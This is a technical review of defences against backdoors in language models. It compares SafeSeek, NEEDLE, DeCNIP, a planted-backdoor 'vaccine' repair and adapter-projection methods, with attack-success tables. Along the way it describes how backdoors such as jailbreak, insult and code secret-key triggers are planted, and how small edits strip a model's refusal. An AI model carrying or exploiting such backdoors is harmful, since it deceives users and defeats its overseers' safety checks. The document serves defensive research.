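A sparsity penalty keeps the clean model large and the backdoor circuit small. With *c* for a neuron's value in the clean mask and *k* for its value in the backdoor mask, the penalty is

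c × k + 0.5 × (1 − c) + 5 × k

| The neuron is in | c | k | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The clean model only | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| The backdoor circuit only | 0 | 1 | 5.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 6 |

The penalty is lowest when a neuron stays in the clean model and out of the circuit, so a neuron enters the circuit only if the backdoor needs it. But once a neuron is in the circuit, keeping it in the clean model as well adds only half a point to the penalty. The penalty therefore does little to separate the circuit from the clean model.

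### What "sparsity" refers to

The results use "sparsity" in two ways. For the clean model, it is the share of neurons that the mask removed, which was 0.42% for one backdoor in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and 0.18% for the same backdoor in Qwen3-8B. For the backdoor circuit, it is the share that the mask removed to isolate the circuit, which was 98.3% in Llama and 93.2% in Qwen. The circuits therefore contain 1.7% and 6.8% of the neurons, about 4 and 38 times as many as the repair removes.

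The paper's own overlap figures show that the removed neurons are not the whole backdoor circuit, although the abstract treats them as such when it describes "a backdoor circuit with 0.42% sparsity". The part shared by the clean model and the backdoor circuit has a sparsity of 98.30% in Llama and 93.25% in Qwen, so it covers 1.70% and 6.75% of the network. This overlap is almost the whole circuit, although Yu and colleagues read the high sparsity values as a sign that the backdoor is separate from normal abilities. The other backdoors in the study show the same pattern.

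Nearly all the neurons that can run the backdoor by themselves therefore remain in the repaired model. The repair seems to work by removing a different, smaller set that the backdoor needs when the rest of the network is present. This is not a problem as long as the backdoor stays off, but it makes "cutting out the circuit" an inaccurate description of the repair.

### What removing the neurons achieved

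Yu and colleagues planted three backdoors in each of the two models by training LoRA adapters on 1,000 samples, 10% of them poisoned. In the first, a nonsense phrase at the start of a prompt makes the model refuse. In the second, which they call a jailbreak backdoor, the letters "cf" anywhere in the prompt make it answer harmful requests. In the third, rewriting a news story as poetry makes the model mislabel its topic.

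They trained the masks for about half an hour on 100 examples from the dataset they had used to plant the backdoor. They then tested the repaired models on data of the same kind ("in domain") and on a different dataset ("out of domain"). The table gives attack success rates in per cent before and after the repair.

| Model and backdoor | Neurons removed | In domain, before | After | Out of domain, before | After |
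|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, refusal | 0.42 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 0.4 |
| Llama, jailbreak | 0.13 | 90.6 | 5.5 | 96.1 | 5.5 |
| Llama, mislabelling | 0.14 | 100.0 | 15.2 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| Qwen, refusal | 0.18 | 98.8 | 1.2 | 99.6 | 5.5 |
| Qwen, jailbreak | 0.13 | 85.6 | 6.3 | 89.5 | 6.3 |
| Qwen, mislabelling | 0.08 | 100.0 | 10.9 | 100.0 | 6.6 |

The fall from 100% to 0.4% reported in the abstract is for the backdoor that causes refusals, so the jailbreak rows are more relevant to safety. Those results are also very good, although about one in 18 triggered requests still succeeds on Llama and one in 16 on Qwen.

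The mislabelling backdoor was the hardest to remove. On Llama, it still worked on 30.1% of poems from the second news dataset. This may be because its trigger is a writing style, which is vaguer than a fixed string, but on Qwen the same repair worked better on the second dataset than on the first.

The repair did little harm to general ability. Scores on school mathematics, general knowledge and common-sense reasoning were never more than 3.3 points below the backdoored model's.

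### A score of zero from a broken model

To test whether the hard threshold matters, Yu and colleagues repeated the refusal repair on Llama without the straight-through gradient. Attack success was 0.0% both in and out of domain, slightly better than with the full method, but only because the model no longer wrote anything sensible. Its accuracy on school mathematics had also fallen to 0.0%, and its general knowledge score was 25.9%, about chance on a four-option test.

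This mask removed only 0.10% of the neurons, less than a quarter of what the working version removed, so its size was no sign that the repair had failed. A low attack success rate or a small mask is evidence of a good repair only if the model can still do other things.

A model broken by pruning can also show high attack success even if the backdoor no longer works. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) pruned models with a backdoor that makes answers strongly negative in tone, without using the trigger to choose what to prune. Removing half of the attention heads or feed-forward layers cut attack success from 46% to about 26%, but it also cut general knowledge scores from 58% to about 44%. Removing 90% left knowledge at chance and raised attack success to between 61% and 81%. Backdoors that suppress refusal were easier to prune away, but the models still lost about a quarter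 of their knowledge score. SafeSeek's small losses therefore depend on knowing what to look for, as well as on the backdoor being stored in a few places.

### The neurons behind ordinary refusal

Yu and colleagues also used paired masks on undamaged models to look for the parts that produce refusal. One mask leaves an unsafe model, and the other leaves a refusal circuit. The masks apply to feed-forward neurons and whole attention heads, the parallel units of an attention block.

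In Llama, removing 3.03% of the heads and 0.79% of the neurons raised the attack success rate from 0.8% to 96.9% on harmful requests, and from 7.9% to 81.5% on AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for AI agents. Llama's general knowledge score fell by 5.5 points. Qwen lost its refusals just as completely, but its knowledge score fell by only 2.2 points. In another version for Llama, removing 0.32% of the neurons and no heads raised the two attack success rates to 96.1% and 96.6%, whereas removing 8.89% of the heads and no neurons raised both to only about 60%.

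This is strong evidence that a small edit can destroy refusal. It is weaker evidence that the removed parts are the refusal mechanism, because the training loss rewarded any mask that made the model unsafe, and Eswar and colleagues found that very different sets of rows can have the same effect on refusal.

The claim that the refusal circuit is enough by itself is even weaker. That circuit keeps 0.32% of Llama's attention heads and 1.38% of its neurons, and its attack success rate is 0.0%. But a network with so little left may be unable to write a harmful answer, and Yu and colleagues report no test of whether it refuses harmless requests.

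They also use the masks to select neurons for retraining. They don't report how many of the neurons they removed to stop a backdoor are also involved in ordinary refusal. If some are, removing a backdoor could weaken refusal, and NEEDLE's designers found such a conflict.

### NEEDLE: a backdoor as one direction

NEEDLE, from *Removing the Needle in the Haystack* (Kim, Lampos and Drayson, October 2026), uses the difference a trigger makes to the running state instead of selecting neurons. Kim and colleagues took 100 ordinary prompts, added the trigger to a copy of each, and averaged the running state at a given layer over the tokens of the model's answers, separately for the ordinary and triggered prompts. The triggered average minus the ordinary average, after a small adjustment and scaling to length 1, is the backdoor direction *b* for that layer.

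Kim and colleagues found that the direction makes words related to the backdoor's behaviour more likely. These words included "stupid" and "idiots" for a backdoor that insults the user, and "KEY" and "SECRET" for one that inserts a secret key into computer code. Random directions gave unrelated words.

The simplest repair would remove this direction from everything the model writes. If *v* is a neuron's output vector, the edit is

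new v = v − (b · v) × b

Afterwards the neuron can fire as strongly as before but adds nothing along *b*. However, *b* points partly towards refusal, so the edit also removes some of each neuron's contribution to refusal.

Kim and colleagues measured how much *b* overlaps with the model's refusal directions. They had the backdoored model respond to harmful requests, paired 100 refusals with 100 compliant answers, and extracted the average difference plus three further directions in which the pairs varied. On a scale where 0 means no overlap and 1 means that *b* lies entirely within the refusal directions, the insult backdoor scored 0.40 in Gemma-3-4B and 0.59 in Qwen3-4B. With only the average difference, the scores were 0.11 and 0.29, so checking that direction alone would have missed most of the overlap. The code backdoor scored below 0.2, while a backdoor that causes refusals scored highest,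 at 0.62 in Gemma and 0.86 in Qwen.

Removing the three extra directions from Gemma's activations at one layer, while keeping the average difference, lowered the refusal rate on a set of harmful requests from 95.3% to 26.6%. Random changes of the same size lowered it only to between 64% and 74%.

### Removing the backdoor without touching refusal

NEEDLE avoids the conflict by making the correction along a different line. It first takes the part of *b* that lies outside the refusal directions, called *u*, and then edits each output vector by

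new v = v − (b · v / |u|²) × u

A two-dimensional example shows the difference. Let the first coordinate be refusal, let b = (0.6, 0.8), and let a neuron's output vector be v = (2, 1). Then b · v = 2.

| | Output vector | Component along b | Contribution to refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the edit | (2, 1) | 2 | 2 |
| Simple removal | (0.8, −0.6) | 0 | 0.8 |
| NEEDLE, with u = (0, 0.8) | (2, −1.5) | 0 | 2 |

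Both edits remove the neuron's component along the backdoor direction, but simple removal also cuts its contribution to refusal from 2 to 0.8. NEEDLE keeps that contribution at 2 but requires a larger edit, changing the other coordinate by 2.5, while simple removal makes a total change of 2. The more *b* overlaps with the refusal directions, the shorter *u* becomes and the larger the edit has to be. If *b* lay entirely within the refusal directions, *u* would be zero and no edit could remove the backdoor component while preserving the contribution to refusal.

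NEEDLE applies this edit to the output matrices of attention and feed-forward blocks from layer 12 to layer 34, one layer at a time. An edit in layer 12 changes what layer 13 receives, so the refusal signal can drift even though each edit protects it. After editing each layer, NEEDLE runs the partly edited model, compares its refusal signal with that of the backdoored model, and adjusts the feed-forward output matrix to correct any difference. The edits and adjustments are calculated directly from formulas, without training.

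Kim and colleagues tested the parts separately on Gemma with the insult backdoor. Before the repair, the backdoored model's harmfulness score was 47.5%.

| Edit | Attack success (%) | Rise in harmfulness score (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the backdoor direction only | 5.5 | 14.0 |
| Also protect one refusal direction | 2.0 | 11.6 |
| Protect four, without correcting drift | 2.0 | 6.7 |
| Full NEEDLE | 3.0 | 5.8 |

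Removing the backdoor direction without protection made the model clearly less safe, and protecting four refusal directions prevented more than half of that harm. On Qwen, harm rose by 12.8 points with simple removal and by 4.0 points with the full method. Correcting for drift contributed little in this test, a difference of about seven answers out of 749.

### Six backdoors in two model families

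The main trials cover Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B, each with three planted behaviours: insulting the user, refusing harmless requests, and inserting a secret key into code. Both models were tested with two triggers, the word "BadMagic" and a sentence giving the current year. Without a repair, every backdoor worked at least 97.5% of the time.

Kim and colleagues compared NEEDLE with four other defences. Only one of them, labelled "retraining" in the table, also uses the trigger. It fine-tunes the model on 100 ordinary prompts with the trigger inserted and the normal answers kept, so that the model learns to ignore the trigger. All figures in the table are percentages.

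| Model, backdoor and trigger | Attack success, NEEDLE | Attack success, retraining | Harmfulness, no repair | Harmfulness, NEEDLE | Harmfulness, retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, insult, word | 3.0 | 0.0 | 47.5 | 53.4 | 47.9 |
| Gemma, insult, year | 0.5 | 0.0 | 64.3 | 67.3 | 43.3 |
| Gemma, refusal, word | 0.0 | 0.5 | 6.8 | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Gemma, refusal, year | 6.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 8.7 | 23.2 |
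| Gemma, code, word | 0.0 | 84.0 | 23.1 | 24.0 | 36.3 |
| Gemma, code, year | 0.0 | 91.5 | 23.4 | 23.9 | 35.8 |
| Qwen, insult, word | 2.0 | 1.0 | 37.4 | 41.4 | 40.5 |
| Qwen, insult, year | 1.0 | 0.0 | 57.0 | 28.5 | 37.4 |
| Qwen, refusal, word | 11.5 | 0.5 | 4.4 | 6.9 | 23.4 |
| Qwen, refusal, year | 15.5 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 2.9 | 18.7 |
| Qwen, code, word | 0.0 | 85.5 | 24.8 | 24.7 | 25.2 |
| Qwen, code, year | 0.0 | 90.0 | 24.8 | 22.8 | 25.2 |

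NEEDLE's average attack success rate was 1.7% on Gemma and 5.0% on Qwen, the lowest of the five defences on both models. Its advantage over retraining comes entirely from the code backdoors, as retraining had the lower attack success rate on seven of the other eight. Retraining used the same 100 general prompts for every backdoor, while NEEDLE used coding prompts to find the direction of the code backdoors, which fire only on coding requests. A defender who knew about such a backdoor would surely retrain on coding prompts too.

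The better argument for NEEDLE is that it changes the model's other behaviour less than retraining does. Retraining sharply raised the harmfulness score of all four models with a refusal backdoor, and of Gemma with the code backdoors. NEEDLE raised it by about nine points at most, and lowered relative performance on general benchmarks by less than 1% on average.

Refusal backdoors were the hardest for NEEDLE, as the overlap would suggest. Kim and colleagues had to estimate the direction for these backdoors differently. They took the model's answer to the plain prompt and measured the running state on that answer twice, once after the plain prompt and once after the triggered one. Without using the same answer both times, the comparison would mostly have picked up the difference between refusing and answering.

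In further trials with the insult backdoor, NEEDLE cut the attack success rate from 100% to 0.5% in Gemma-3-12B. The rate fell to 5% and 2% in versions of the two smaller models that had been backdoored by training all their weights instead of an adapter. A single direction per layer is evidently enough to capture a simple backdoor, even when training could change any weight.

### Whether refusal itself survives

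NEEDLE measures refusal better, since Kim and colleagues tested 749 harmful requests after every repair, but none of their six backdoors makes a model answer harmful requests. SafeSeek is more relevant in its choice of backdoor, since Yu and colleagues removed one that does, but they did not count refusals of harmful requests without the trigger.

SafeSeek instead reports ROUGE, a score for how many words an answer shares with a reference text. For the jailbreak backdoor, the prompts are harmful requests, so the reference is presumably a refusal. On Llama, the in-domain score rose from 13.1% to 92.0% for triggered requests after the repair and fell from 100.0% to 94.7% for untriggered ones. On Qwen, the untriggered score fell from 92.9% to 82.5% in domain but rose a little out of domain. Most refusals seem to have survived, but a reworded refusal also lowers ROUGE, so the size of any loss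 is unclear. SafeSeek's results for the refusal and mislabelling backdoors include no harmful requests.

NEEDLE keeps refusal close to the level of the *backdoored* model, which may already refuse poorly. Gemma with the insult backdoor and the year trigger gave harmful answers to 64.3% of harmful requests before the repair and 67.3% after it. Kim and colleagues use the backdoored model as their safety baseline and give no harmfulness scores for the original models, so we can't tell from their results how much the poisoning had already weakened refusal. Where refusal was strong before the repair, a small rise in the harmfulness score can be a large relative increase. For Gemma with a refusal backdoor, the score roughly doubled with either trigger.

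On Qwen, NEEDLE's apparent safety improvement, an average drop of 3.7 points in the score, comes from the insult backdoor with the year trigger, where the score fell by 28.5 points for no obvious reason. Without that case, the score rises by 1.2 points on average.

A jailbreak backdoor would be a hard test for NEEDLE. Its trigger turns refusals into answers, so the backdoor direction would probably point largely against refusal, and protecting the refusal directions would leave little of it to remove. However, in ToxScreen, Hughes and colleagues found that a backdoor's direction often does not match the direction of the behaviour it causes, so the backdoor and refusal directions may overlap less than this reasoning suggests.

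### What a known trigger assumes

Both methods assume the defender has already found the trigger, which is the hardest part of the work. They have fewer side effects than retraining, and they change the model itself. A defender who knew the exact trigger could instead delete it from incoming prompts, but that would fail if altered versions of the trigger also activated the backdoor.

Altered versions of a trigger often set off the backdoor too. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) tested fragments of a five-token trigger and found that a single token set off the backdoor about half the time in one small Gemma model. In Llama-3.1-8B, fragments of three or more tokens often set it off. Hughes and colleagues trained a backdoor on phrases for Joe Biden, and in Llama-3.1-8B the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also set it off, in up to 97% of cases.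 A repair aimed at the mechanism these variants share might cover them, but neither Yu and colleagues nor Kim and colleagues report a test with altered triggers.

To find the trigger, Kim and colleagues suggest pairing NEEDLE with a scanner such as the one Bullwinkel and colleagues built at Microsoft. The scanner prompts a model with the formatting that normally comes before a user's message, which often makes the model reproduce its poisoned training examples. It then searches that text for recurring strings that affect the model as a trigger would. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a backdoor that produces a fixed output, and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models.

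Less convenient triggers are harder to find. Hughes and colleagues ranked about 24,000 candidate strings by how often each set off the unwanted behaviour. The real trigger came first in only 14 of 28 cases, even though they had put it on the list, and automated searches that built a trigger from scratch never found it. *Discovering Backdoor Triggers* reports success in finding triggers defined by meaning rather than wording in toy backdoors, but failure in more realistic settings. The repair can't be more reliable than the search for the trigger, unless the defender uses a method that doesn't need one.

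Knowing one trigger is also little help against other backdoors in the same model. In *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026) trained models with up to eight backdoors to ignore one trigger at a time. In Llama-3.1-8B, removing a backdoor that switches the output to German also suppressed one that switches it to French. Removing either of two backdoors that change the text to capitals or lower case suppressed the French one too. But two backdoors that produce a fixed sentence, "MY NAME IS BOB" or "MY NAME IS ALICE", still worked almost every time after the researchers removed any of the other kinds.

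## Repairing a backdoor without the trigger or a clean copy

Someone who downloads a language model's weights from a public site usually doesn't know whether the model has a backdoor, what would trigger it or what it would do, and has no trustworthy copy for comparison. SafeSeek and NEEDLE work without a clean copy, but both require the trigger. Without the trigger, a defender also can't directly check whether a repair worked.

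Further training on clean data is the obvious remedy, but it can leave the backdoor in place. Luong and Chen (2026), in *Why LoRA Fails to Forget*, report that it works poorly with LoRA adapters, mainly because the updates are too weak. Training all the weights can also fail. Li and Kim (2026), in *Purifying Generative LLMs from Backdoors without Prior Knowledge or Clean Reference*, fine-tuned five backdoored versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat on 200 clean examples. The average attack success rate was 82.0% before fine-tuning and 82.7% after.

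*Patcher* (2026) repairs a model after a user has reported one triggered prompt and the model's answer to it. The method picks out suspicious tokens in that prompt, inserts them at random places in other harmful prompts, and uses the results to patch the model. Other methods are meant to work without such a report, but most rely on some other knowledge of the attack.

### Searching for strings that act like the trigger

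DeCNIP, Li and colleagues' pruning method, searches for strings that have the same effect as the trigger. It doesn't need to find the exact trigger, since altered versions can also set off a backdoor.

The search builds on a finding by Li and colleagues, who compared the model's internal states on harmless prompts, harmful prompts, and harmful prompts with the trigger. In the first layer, the states for the two harmful groups were similar. By the middle layers, the states for triggered prompts had moved towards the harmless ones, and near the last layer they were closer to the harmless states than to the untriggered harmful ones. The trigger apparently causes the later layers to process a harmful request as if it were harmless.

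DeCNIP therefore searches for a string that makes the model's output on harmful requests resemble its output on harmless ones:

1. Put "!!!" in front of 50 harmful requests.
2. Measure how far the model's word probabilities on these requests are from its probabilities on harmless prompts.
3. For each of the three tokens, use gradients to find replacements that should reduce this distance.
4. Create a batch of variants, each with one random replacement from these candidates, and keep the best variant.
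5. Count how many of the harmful requests the model now answers. If the share exceeds a threshold, save the string. Then repeat from step 2.

Most of the saved strings are gibberish. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, for example, "Lighting derived!" had much the same effect as the planted trigger "cf". Across four backdoors in Llama-2-7B-Chat, the strings worked on 80.3% of requests on average and the real triggers on 82.4%.

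But the search still depends on knowing the trigger, because Li and colleagues set the threshold in step 5 at 90% of the original trigger's success rate, which a defender can't calculate without it. A lower threshold might admit strings unrelated to the backdoor. Researchers originally developed this kind of search, GCG, to make undamaged models answer harmful requests. Li and colleagues don't report running the search on a clean model, so finding such a string isn't evidence that a model has a backdoor.

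Trigger search has also worked in models that write by filling in masked text rather than from left to right. *Mitigating Backdoors in Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) describes a search followed by training an adapter on 512 clean prompts, with the model's own outputs as the target. This method cut mean attack success from 95% to 1% without using a clean reference model. That is much better than the result Hughes and colleagues got from automated searches in ordinary language models, but it doesn't show that the same search would work in those models.

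### Turning down a tenth of a per cent of the neurons

In DeCNIP, a "neuron" is any output of the three weight matrices in a feed-forward block, so the term is again wider than a hidden unit. Li and colleagues average each neuron's activation over harmful requests that contain the strings they found. They compare this with the neuron's normal level, which is the midpoint between its average on harmless prompts and its average on harmful prompts without the strings. A neuron with positive averages counts as "backdoor critical" if it passes both of these tests:

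triggered − normal > η

(triggered − normal) / normal > λ

For Llama-2-7B-Chat, η is 1 and λ is 0.25. A neuron whose activation rises from 2.0 to 3.5 passes both tests. One whose activation rises from 8.0 to 9.5 gains the same amount but fails the second test, because the increase is only 19%. In two of the three matrices, a neuron also qualifies if its activation changes sign and moves by more than η, for example from −0.8 to 0.6.

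Between 0.04% and 0.13% of neurons qualified, depending on the model and the backdoor. DeCNIP multiplies their weights by 0.1 instead of deleting them. The table shows why, using the backdoor triggered by "Discussing OpenAI". All figures are percentages, and the coding score is the share of programming problems solved on the first attempt.

| Weights multiplied by | Llama-3.1-8B, attack success | Llama-3.1-8B, coding | Qwen3-8B, attack success | Qwen3-8B, coding |
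|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no repair) | 86.5 | 48.9 | 78.5 | 81.0 |
| 0.5 | 15.3 | 48.8 | 68.5 | 80.2 |
| 0.25 | 1.8 | 48.5 | 41.7 | 79.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 47.9 | 4.7 | 79.3 |
| 0.01 | 0.3 | 4.5 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| 0 (deleted) | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 |

Deleting these neurons destroys the models' ability to write code, so they clearly do much more than run the backdoor. (One table in the paper lists 0.01 as the setting for all models, presumably by mistake.)

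The right factor is also hard to find without the trigger. In Qwen3-8B, a factor of 0.25 leaves the backdoor working on 42% of requests, and 0.01 ruins coding ability. A defender would notice the loss of coding ability, but could test for a surviving backdoor only with the strings from the search.

### DeCNIP's results on six models

Li and colleagues planted four backdoors in each model, each of which made the model answer harmful requests. They tested the repaired models on 712 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench. They counted an attack as successful only if one classifier labelled the answer unsafe and another labelled it as following the request. The table shows the average result across the four backdoors, in per cent.

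| Model | Original trigger, before repair | Original trigger, after repair | Strings found by the search, after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 82.4 | 10.5 | 9.4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 81.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B-It | 30.0 | 0.3 | 4.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 67.9 | 1.5 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3-8B | 64.5 | 0.2 | 2.1 |

The drop for the original triggers is the best evidence that the gibberish strings and the real triggers act through the same neurons.

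The paper's headline figure, a relative reduction in attack success of more than 95%, is an average over these five models. Its summary table gives lower averages for Llama-3.1 and Qwen3 than the detailed results do. Calculated from the detailed results, the reduction is 94.9% for the strings found by the search and 96.1% for the original triggers. In the sixth model, Llama-2-70B-Chat, attack success fell from 56.5% to 7.3%, a relative reduction of 87%.

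The repaired models kept about 97% of their scores on conversation, coding and instruction-following tests. The largest average loss was in conversation, where Qwen2.5 kept 90% of its score.

Many of the attacks were weak before repair. In preliminary tests on two models, the original triggers worked on only 18% to 70% of harmful requests, depending on the model, the trigger and its position. In the main tests, the range was 21% to 88%. The weakest attack, JailbreakEdit, worked less than 30% of the time in three models. It also left Gemma solving only 1% of coding problems, compared with about 60% after the other attacks, so a real attacker would be unlikely to publish that model. But weak attacks don't explain DeCNIP's success, because it also reduced the success rates of three strong backdoors in Llama-3.1 from over 80% to below 1%.

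Li and colleagues aim for the repaired models to refuse harmful requests that contain no trigger, but they don't report how often the models do so. The models evidently refuse most requests that contain the trigger, so a large drop in refusals without it is unlikely. A smaller drop could go unnoticed, as could an increase in refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

### Backdoors stored in many layers

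If a backdoor occupied only a few layers, repair could focus on them, and early work suggested that it might. *Analyzing And Editing Inner Mechanisms of Backdoored Language Models* (Lamparth and Reuel, 2023) found that the feed-forward blocks in early layers and the model's initial representation of the trigger's tokens mattered most. According to Li and Kim, the largest model in that work had 355 million parameters.

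Li and Kim got a different result in Llama-2-7B-Chat, which has 32 layers. They removed parts of the update that created a backdoor and checked whether the trigger still worked.

| Part of the poisoned update removed | Does the backdoor still work? |
|---|---|
| All attention changes | Yes |
| All feed-forward changes | No |
| Feed-forward changes in fewer than 12 consecutive layers | Yes |
| Feed-forward changes in 12 or more consecutive layers | No |
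| Feed-forward and attention changes in 4 to 6 consecutive layers | No |

The position of the removed layers didn't matter, and the backdoor still worked after the researchers shuffled the feed-forward changes among the layers. They conclude that many feed-forward blocks redundantly store the link between trigger and behaviour, and that the attention changes mostly amplify the trigger's signal.

They also claim that any single changed block can activate the backdoor, which doesn't fit their own results. Removing the changes from 12 layers eliminates the backdoor, even though 20 changed feed-forward blocks remain. A safer reading is that many blocks contribute and the backdoor can survive losing about a third of them. Attention matters more in some models than in others. When Li and Kim repaired feed-forward neurons and two attention heads in Mistral-7B-Instruct, the attack still succeeded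 53.3% of the time. Repairing eight heads instead of two lowered this to 8.1%.

An edit confined to a few layers will therefore probably fail. Editing a tiny share of neurons can still work if the edit reaches enough layers, and DeCNIP goes through every layer in turn. But such an edit may leave most of the stored association in place. SafeSeek's results are consistent with this, since the repaired model kept nearly all the neurons that could run the backdoor on their own.

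### Planting backdoors to find the existing one

Li and Kim's repair makes use of this redundancy. The defender plants new backdoors in copies of the suspicious model, sees which neurons they change most, and assumes that the attacker's backdoor uses the same neurons:

1. Take 500 ordinary instructions and make a poisoned version of each, with an invented trigger and an unwanted response.
2. Fine-tune one copy of the suspicious model on both sets, and another copy on the ordinary instructions only.
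3. Subtract the weights of the second copy from those of the first. What remains is mostly the effect of the new backdoor.
4. Repeat with other instructions and triggers until there are six such differences.
5. Score every feed-forward neuron and suppress those with the highest scores.
6. Fine-tune the result on 200 clean examples to restore fluency.

The score combines how much the planted backdoors change a neuron and how well the changes agree:

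score = average size of the change + 0.01 × average agreement

Agreement is the cosine similarity between each pair of changes, with negative values counted as zero. Suppose that two planted backdoors change a neuron's weights by (0.03, 0.04) and (0.06, 0.08). The sizes of these changes are 0.05 and 0.10, which average 0.075. The changes point in the same direction, so their agreement is 1 and the score is 0.085. If the second change were (−0.08, 0.06), the average size would be the same, but the agreement would be zero and the score would be 0.075.

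Li and Kim's tests support the idea of a shared direction less strongly than their analogy suggests. They compare the procedure to a vaccine, in which exposure to several variants reveals what they share. On a backdoor that makes the model refuse harmless requests, ranking neurons by size alone reduced attack success from 100% to 10.3%. Ranking by agreement alone left it at 77.0%, and the combined score gave 10.7%. Including agreement raised average accuracy on ordinary tasks by about half a point. Using more variants did help, lowering attack success from 40.9% with one planted backdoor to 10.7% with six.

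Both copies in each pair start with the attacker's backdoor, so it largely cancels out in the subtraction. The defender therefore needs no clean reference model. But because the defender never examines the attacker's backdoor directly, the repair depends on the planted backdoors being similar enough to it.

When the defender can change all the weights, the method resets neurons to random values: 3% of them in Llama-2-7B-Chat and 8% in the 13-billion-parameter version. When the defender can change only an adapter, it zeroes 35% or 40% of the adapter's feed-forward changes. The table gives attack success rates as percentages, averaged over five ways of planting each backdoor.

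| Model and backdoor | No repair | Repair of the full model | Repair of the adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, insults | 28.2 | 2.1 | 0.9 |
| Llama-2-13B, insults | 52.4 | 3.2 | 3.5 |
| Mistral-7B, insults | 57.8 | 3.6 | 5.6 |
| Llama-2-7B, refusal of harmless requests | 82.0 | 6.7 | 10.8 |
| Llama-2-13B, refusal of harmless requests | 84.8 | 26.5 | 12.9 |

The choice of neurons matters. When Li and Kim picked adapter neurons at random and then fine-tuned, the refusal backdoor in Llama-2-7B still worked 65.4% of the time. They also used the same learning rates for all the methods they compared. CROW, a competing method, had used a rate five times the usual one, and simple fine-tuning at that rate also greatly reduced attack success.

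The repair also restored some of the ability lost in the attack. In Llama-2-7B with an insult backdoor, the attack had lowered a conversation score from 6.3 to 3.5 out of 10, and the full-model repair raised it to 5.7.

### Guessing what kind of backdoor to plant

"Without prior knowledge" in the paper's title is too strong, because in the main results the planted backdoors match the attack that the repair is meant to remove. Li and Kim also tested the repair without this match, by planting insult backdoors with one kind of trigger. The neurons they found could also be used to remove insult backdoors with other kinds of trigger, and in one case attack success fell from 60% to 5%. But on a backdoor that causes refusals, attack success fell only from 98.8% to 84.3%, whereas it fell to 7.5% when the planted backdoors matched.

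The defender therefore has to guess the backdoor's behaviour, but not its trigger. This fits with Bouger and colleagues' finding that removing one backdoor suppressed some others in the same model and left the rest intact. A larger collection of planted backdoors might cover more cases. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) propose something similar in ProtoPurify, which builds a pool of "backdoor vectors" from clean and backdoored models and uses it to edit suspicious models.

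None of Li and Kim's backdoors makes a model answer harmful requests. Their third kind, tested in code-writing models, makes the model insert a malicious line into programs. A defender could train copies of the model on harmful answers to plant a backdoor that removes refusal, but nobody has shown that the method would then work as well. The method's last step could also weaken safety slightly, since Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary instructions can erode refusal. Li and Kim measured general ability but not refusal of harmful requests.

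### Repairing the most influential modules

*Curvature-Guided Module Localization for Low-Rank Detoxification of Backdoored Large Language Models* (Raftari, Mahdavi and colleagues, 2026) selects whole modules rather than neurons. It uses activation patching to find modules that carry the trigger's effect, and combines this with an estimate of curvature, which describes how sharply the model's output responds to changes in a module's weights. The estimate uses K-FAC, a richer approximation than the diagonal of the Fisher matrix, which IRR used for a similar purpose. The method then adds a low-rank correction, similar in form to a LoRA adapter, to only the most influential modules.

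In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the repair substantially reduced malicious responses to triggers at the beginning, middle and end of prompts, and preserved normal behaviour. The defender doesn't need to retrain the whole model. However, patching a trigger's effect normally requires prompts that contain the trigger, so the method probably needs them, as SafeSeek and NEEDLE do. The tested model is also small, with about an eighth of the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B.

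### Removing directions from an adapter

Someone who downloads only an adapter is better off, because they can get the base model from its original developer. Any backdoor must then be in the adapter.

Fu and Gao (2026), in *Suppression Is Not Erasure*, reproduce a method from a separate paper by Li and Kim that removes suspected backdoor directions from both ends of the adapter's update ΔW:

ΔW′ = (I − UUᵀ) ΔW (I − VVᵀ)

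Here I is the identity matrix, V holds the suspected directions in the module's input, and U holds those in its output. After the repair, input along V has no effect on the update's output, and that output has no component along U. For example, if U and V each contain only the first coordinate direction, the formula sets the first row and first column of the update to zero.

Fu and Gao also tested a simpler version that removes one output direction from each of the adapter's modules. To find these directions, they added a phrase to 12 prompts and measured how the adapter's output changed. In their main tests on a Qwen model with 500 million parameters, removing these directions reduced attack success from 60.4% to 0.0%. Using one shared direction for many modules left it at 24.2%.

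Using a polite ending such as ", thank you" instead of the trigger led to nearly the same direction and also brought attack success to zero. Fu and Gao's mathematical explanation is that an adapter passes every change in its input through a narrow set of channels, and its strongest output direction tends to dominate the result. Their method therefore comes close to deleting the strongest direction in each module, whatever that direction does. This works if the backdoor is the strongest thing the adapter has learned, but in an adapter trained mainly for a useful skill, it could remove part of that skill instead. It also works less well if several directions are about equally strong, as they found in one 4-billion-parameter model.

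These repairs could lower the attack success rate without erasing the backdoor. After the two-sided method, training on five poisoned examples brought attack success back to more than 90% in one pass. A clean model trained the same way stayed at 0% after the first pass but reached 100% after the second. The repaired adapter evidently kept traces of the backdoor, but they saved an attacker only one pass through the five examples. NEEDLE and *LoRA-Patch* (2026) showed the same rapid return.

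*LoRA-Patch* also assumes a trusted base model. It treats a large shift in the refusal direction as a warning sign, and it realigns the suspicious adapter without needing the trigger. In Llama-3.1-8B, five backdoored adapters shifted this direction much further from the base model's than one clean adapter did, but a single clean adapter gives little evidence of how much shift is normal.

### Translating unsafe adapters into safe ones

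Many adapters without a backdoor still lack refusal because their developers never trained it. *You Snooze, You Lose* (Arazzi, Kembu and colleagues, 2026) addresses this case with Neural Weight Translation (NeWTral), a set of neural networks that take an adapter's weights and produce the weights of a safer adapter.

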